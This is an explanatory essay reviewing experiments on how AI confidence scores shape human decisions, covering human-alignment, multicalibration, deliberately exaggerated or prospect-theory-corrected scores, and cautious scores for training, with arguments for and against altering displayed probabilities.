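*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, a participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, guessed the color of a card drawn from the pile, and stated how likely it was to be red. The participant then saw the AI's probability of red and could change the guess. A right final guess earned £0.12 and a wrong one lost the same amount. Each AI score came up twice, once with a pile that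 had more red cards than the score implied and once with correspondingly fewer, so the scores were calibrated by design.

The researchers varied alignment by choosing which cards people saw. In the least aligned group, if the pile had more red cards than the AI's score implied, black cards were more likely to appear among the 21 cards shown. If it had fewer, red cards were more likely to appear. So the cards were misleading about what the score left out. A second group saw cards with the opposite bias, and a third saw a fair sample. A fourth group saw the same misleading cards as the first, but with multicalibrated scores. Each group had about 100 people.

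| Cards shown | Maximum alignment error | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Misleading, with multicalibrated scores | 0.12 | 0.033 |
| Opposite bias | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Fair sample | 0.06 | 0.055 |

The least aligned group had better-calibrated scores than the two groups with other cards, so calibration error would have been a poor guide to which AI suited its users.

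The researchers counted how often people's final guess was the color that made up most of the pile. When the first guess was wrong, the opposite-bias and fair-sample groups each corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often than the least aligned group. But changing the cards also changed the participants' own evidence. In the least aligned group, the AI contradicted people less often, so it had fewer chances to correct them. The best monotone policy was hardly any worse in that group, so the theorem's limit explains little of the gap.

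The comparison with the multicalibrated group is a fairer test of what a designer could achieve, because those participants saw the same kind of cards. Multicalibration improved final guesses by about two points. The evidence was strong for rounds when the first guess was right, but when it was wrong, the probability that multicalibration helped at all was only about 72%. The researchers had also fitted the scores under good conditions, using roughly 6,200 rounds from 260 other players and the actual share of red cards in each pile instead of the color drawn. An insurer sees only whether a claim proved valid, so it would need more cases for the same precision.

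Alignment may also make it easier to learn from experience. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, compare how much a learner loses over T decisions relative to someone who knows the best policy from the start. With L levels of the person's confidence and S possible AI scores, no learner can guarantee a loss that grows more slowly than

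√(L × S × T)

because each combination of confidence and score may call for a different decision. With perfect alignment, their learning rule achieves a loss that grows no faster than

√(L × T × log T)

Going from 10 possible scores to 100 roughly triples the first expression and doesn't affect the second. Without alignment, a reviewer with four levels of confidence and an AI with ten possible scores would have to learn what to do in 40 situations. With alignment, she needs only four switch-points, one for each level of her confidence.

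The researchers ran the rule on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks, none of which had perfect alignment. It lost less than a rule that learned each combination separately, except on the income task. In practice, it only needed the outcome to become more likely as the AI's score rose at each level of the person's confidence, which was roughly true in all the other tasks. These tests used an algorithm as the learner, and nobody has yet checked whether people learn faster too. The rule also requires the outcome of every case, whichever decision the person makes, so an insurer that never investigates the claims it pays couldn't use it.

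### Exaggerating confidence to change what people do

Multicalibration makes a score match the frequency for a particular reader. Another approach changes the score so that it no longer matches any frequency, if people then make better decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, using the same four tasks with 32 questions each. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

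The researchers used data from 246 people to build a model of how people respond to advice. It predicts first whether someone will change their answer at all, which happened about half the time, and then by how much. They used this model to choose a and b in

displayed log-odds = a × original log-odds + b

which applies to the AI's confidence in the answer it gives, so the advice itself never changes. With a = 1 and b = 0, the score stays as it was. With a = 1 and b = 1, 60% becomes 80%, 80% becomes 92%, and no score is below 73%. The fitted value of b was large, apparently because people often ignored advice that seemed unsure.

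The researchers then tested the formula on 50 new people per task in the United States, about half of whom saw exaggerated scores. Accuracy rose on nearly all the tasks. In a test on 100 people in the United Kingdom, exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. When the results from both countries were combined, the gain was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009).

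The first set of participants, who saw unaltered scores, had plenty to gain from following the advice more often:

| Task | People alone | With unaltered advice | Advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Incomes | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

As in the hotel-review experiment, people would have done better by simply copying the advice. The gains were largest where the advice was most accurate. Participants had read that the advice was about 80% accurate, which was too low for paintings and cities, so part of the gains may have come from offsetting that understatement.

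The AI here was much more accurate than its users, which may also explain why exaggeration helped here but not in the photograph experiment by Li and colleagues. In that experiment, the AI was only five points more accurate than people alone, so people had little to gain from following it more often. Exaggeration seems to help only if the AI is much better than its users, and an insurer that knows its AI is much better could tell the reviewers that.

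Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their scores can mislead people and say the method isn't suitable for practical use. They did not test experts. Their participants never learned which advice was right, so they could not discover that the scores were exaggerated.

### Correcting for how people weigh probabilities

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* starts from a different model of the reader. In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe choices under risk, people treat a probability p as if it were

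w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The researchers used γ = 0.71, which an international survey had found for people in the United States. With that value, 10% counts as about 17% and 90% as about 79%. To give a 90% chance its full weight, the screen would have to show 97%. There is no simple formula for this reverse step, so they used an approximation:

displayed score = p^(1/γ) / (p^(1/γ) + (1 − p)^(1/γ))^(1/γ)

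They report that it is off by less than one point on average, but it overshoots near the top of the scale. It turns 90% into 99.8%, when the exact answer is 97%, and 95% into slightly more than 100%, when the exact answer is 99%.

In the first experiment, 150 people saw a forecast of rain for each of 20 days and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the second, 175 people rated how likely they would be to approve each of 20 loans, before and after seeing the AI's estimate of how likely the borrower was to repay. They learned the outcome each time. Different groups saw the model's raw scores, calibrated scores, or a corrected version of either. A fifth group saw corrected scores paired with random outcomes.

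Calibration alone made almost no difference to how closely people's ratings followed the scores. Calibrated scores with the correction correlated most strongly with people's ratings in both experiments, significantly more than every alternative except corrected raw scores in the loan task. Self-rated trust was about the same for all the scores that were related to the outcomes.

A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, and the researchers do not report whether people made more good decisions. The correction pushes scores toward 0% and 100%, which could raise the correlation by itself. Suppose people's ratings follow the displayed score with some random variation, and the correlation is 0.50. Making the scores 50% more spread out would raise it to about 0.65. The group with random outcomes doesn't rule this out, because its members could have learned that the scores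 were worthless and stopped responding to them.

Prospect theory may also be the wrong model of how people read confidence scores. Its weights describe how strongly a probability influences a choice, usually between gambles for money. Someone can underweight a 90% probability when choosing a gamble and still believe the event will happen nine times out of ten.

### A cautious display that teaches caution

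*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports a third use for altered scores, training people to work without the AI. Its 300 participants, all novices, estimated the probability that white blood cells in photographs were cancerous. They judged 100 cells and saw the correct answer after each, then another 100 and saw the AI's prediction instead, and finally 180 with neither.

The AI was right about 94% of the time in all three groups. One group saw the AI's original scores, which understated its accuracy. Another saw calibrated scores, which were at most 10% or at least 90% on more than four fifths of the images. The third saw only the label "cancerous" or "not cancerous".

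Only the cautious scores improved people's own calibration. Among people shown these scores, calibration error, measured as the miscalibration part of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. At the start, when they put the chance of cancer at 90%, the cell was cancerous about 65% of the time on average, and by the end it was about 77%. These two percentages come from the slope of the fitted relation on the log-odds scale, which rose from 0.29 to 0.55, where 1 would be perfect. The other two groups stayed about as overconfident as before.

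People who saw the cautious scores learned to be less certain in general, but they did not learn which cells were difficult. Accuracy rose by about three points in every group, and the cautious group improved no more than the others at distinguishing cancerous cells from harmless ones. The researchers tested people in the same session, so the effect may not last. They also did not include a group that received feedback on its own calibration, which might have had the same effect without altered scores.

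An altered score can affect people's confidence in their own judgment as well as the decision at hand. The researchers cite *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), which found that people's confidence in their own judgment drifts toward the AI's average confidence and stays there. Exaggerated scores could make a reviewer more certain of her own first judgments, including the wrong ones. She might then overrule the AI more often, which is the opposite of what the exaggeration was for.

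### The case for altered scores

People act on how they interpret a confidence score, so a designer who wants good decisions should care more about that interpretation than about the number itself. Suppose the AI is 90% confident that a claim is valid. At the earlier costs of $150 for an investigation and $1,000 for an invalid claim, the reviewer should pay it. But if she treats 90% as 79%, she will think the risk is 21% and investigate, spending $150 to avoid an expected loss of $100. If the screen showed 97%, she would treat it as 90% and pay. On this view, the altered score gives her a more accurate impression of the risk than the calibrated score does.

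Showing an adjusted score works only if the designer knows how the user misreads scores. A colleague who takes numbers literally would read an adjusted score of 97% as a 3% risk, when the true risk is 10%. If investigating another claim with the same true score costs $70, he should investigate, but he will pay the claim instead and be an expected $30 worse off. The adjustment also depends on how the score is worded. The same formula would change "valid, 90%" to 97% and "not valid, 10%" to about 4.5%, and these add up to more than 100%.

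A designer could instead fit the alteration to each reader, and both studies suggest a version of this. That would take many recorded decisions per person, and the fit would go out of date as the person gained experience. Two reviewers discussing the same claim would also see different figures for it. Multicalibrated scores share that drawback, but each score is a real frequency among past claims about which the reviewer felt as she does about this one.

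When the costs are known, a simpler remedy is to show the true 90% and add that investigating is worthwhile only above a 15% risk. The reviewer then does not have to weigh the probability by feel. None of these experiments compared an altered score with a true score plus advice on how to use it.

### The case against

Readers may learn to correct for altered scores. In the dot experiment by Li and Steyvers, people with outcome feedback adapted to overconfident scores within 50 trials. Once a reviewer has learned that 97% means 90%, the alteration no longer affects her decisions, and if the designer exaggerates further, she can learn to correct for that too. Most people don't notice distorted scores without feedback, so the method depends on not telling reviewers how the advice turned out, and the insurer would give up the other benefits of telling them.

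An altered percentage also no longer matches how often the AI is right, so neither a reviewer nor software can use it to calculate expected costs. The designer could instead label the advice "strong" or "weak", since nobody expects such labels to match a frequency. But labels are too coarse for decisions that depend on a threshold. No one has shown that exaggeration still works once people know about it, and people relied less on an AI when Li and colleagues told them it was overconfident.

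The altered score also conflicts with the AI's record of past accuracy. Suppose the AI is right on 90 of 100 claims that the screen showed at 97%. If the scores were calibrated, a result that bad would occur only about once in a thousand times, so a careful reviewer would conclude that the system is faulty. The insurer can log the original scores and audit those. That protects its statistics, but the reviewer still can't check the figure she relied on, even though she may have to answer for the decision.

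She also cannot tell a helpful exaggeration from a self-serving one. A supplier that wants its product to look good would raise the scores in much the same way as a researcher who wants to improve final decisions. If the aim is for reviewers to follow the AI more often, the insurer can tell them that the AI has been right more often than they have and show them the counts. If the insurer doesn't trust them to act on that, it could openly let the AI decide those claims.

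Training is the easiest use to defend, because nobody has to decide a real case with the altered score. The researchers who taught novices with cautious scores reject covert misreporting and say that the calibrated probability should remain available. For their experiment, they trained the AI to predict the average probability that skilled annotators gave each cell, corrected for bias. The cautious score was therefore a poor estimate of the AI's chance of being right, but a trainer could truthfully have labeled it as an estimate of how sure a group of skilled people would be.
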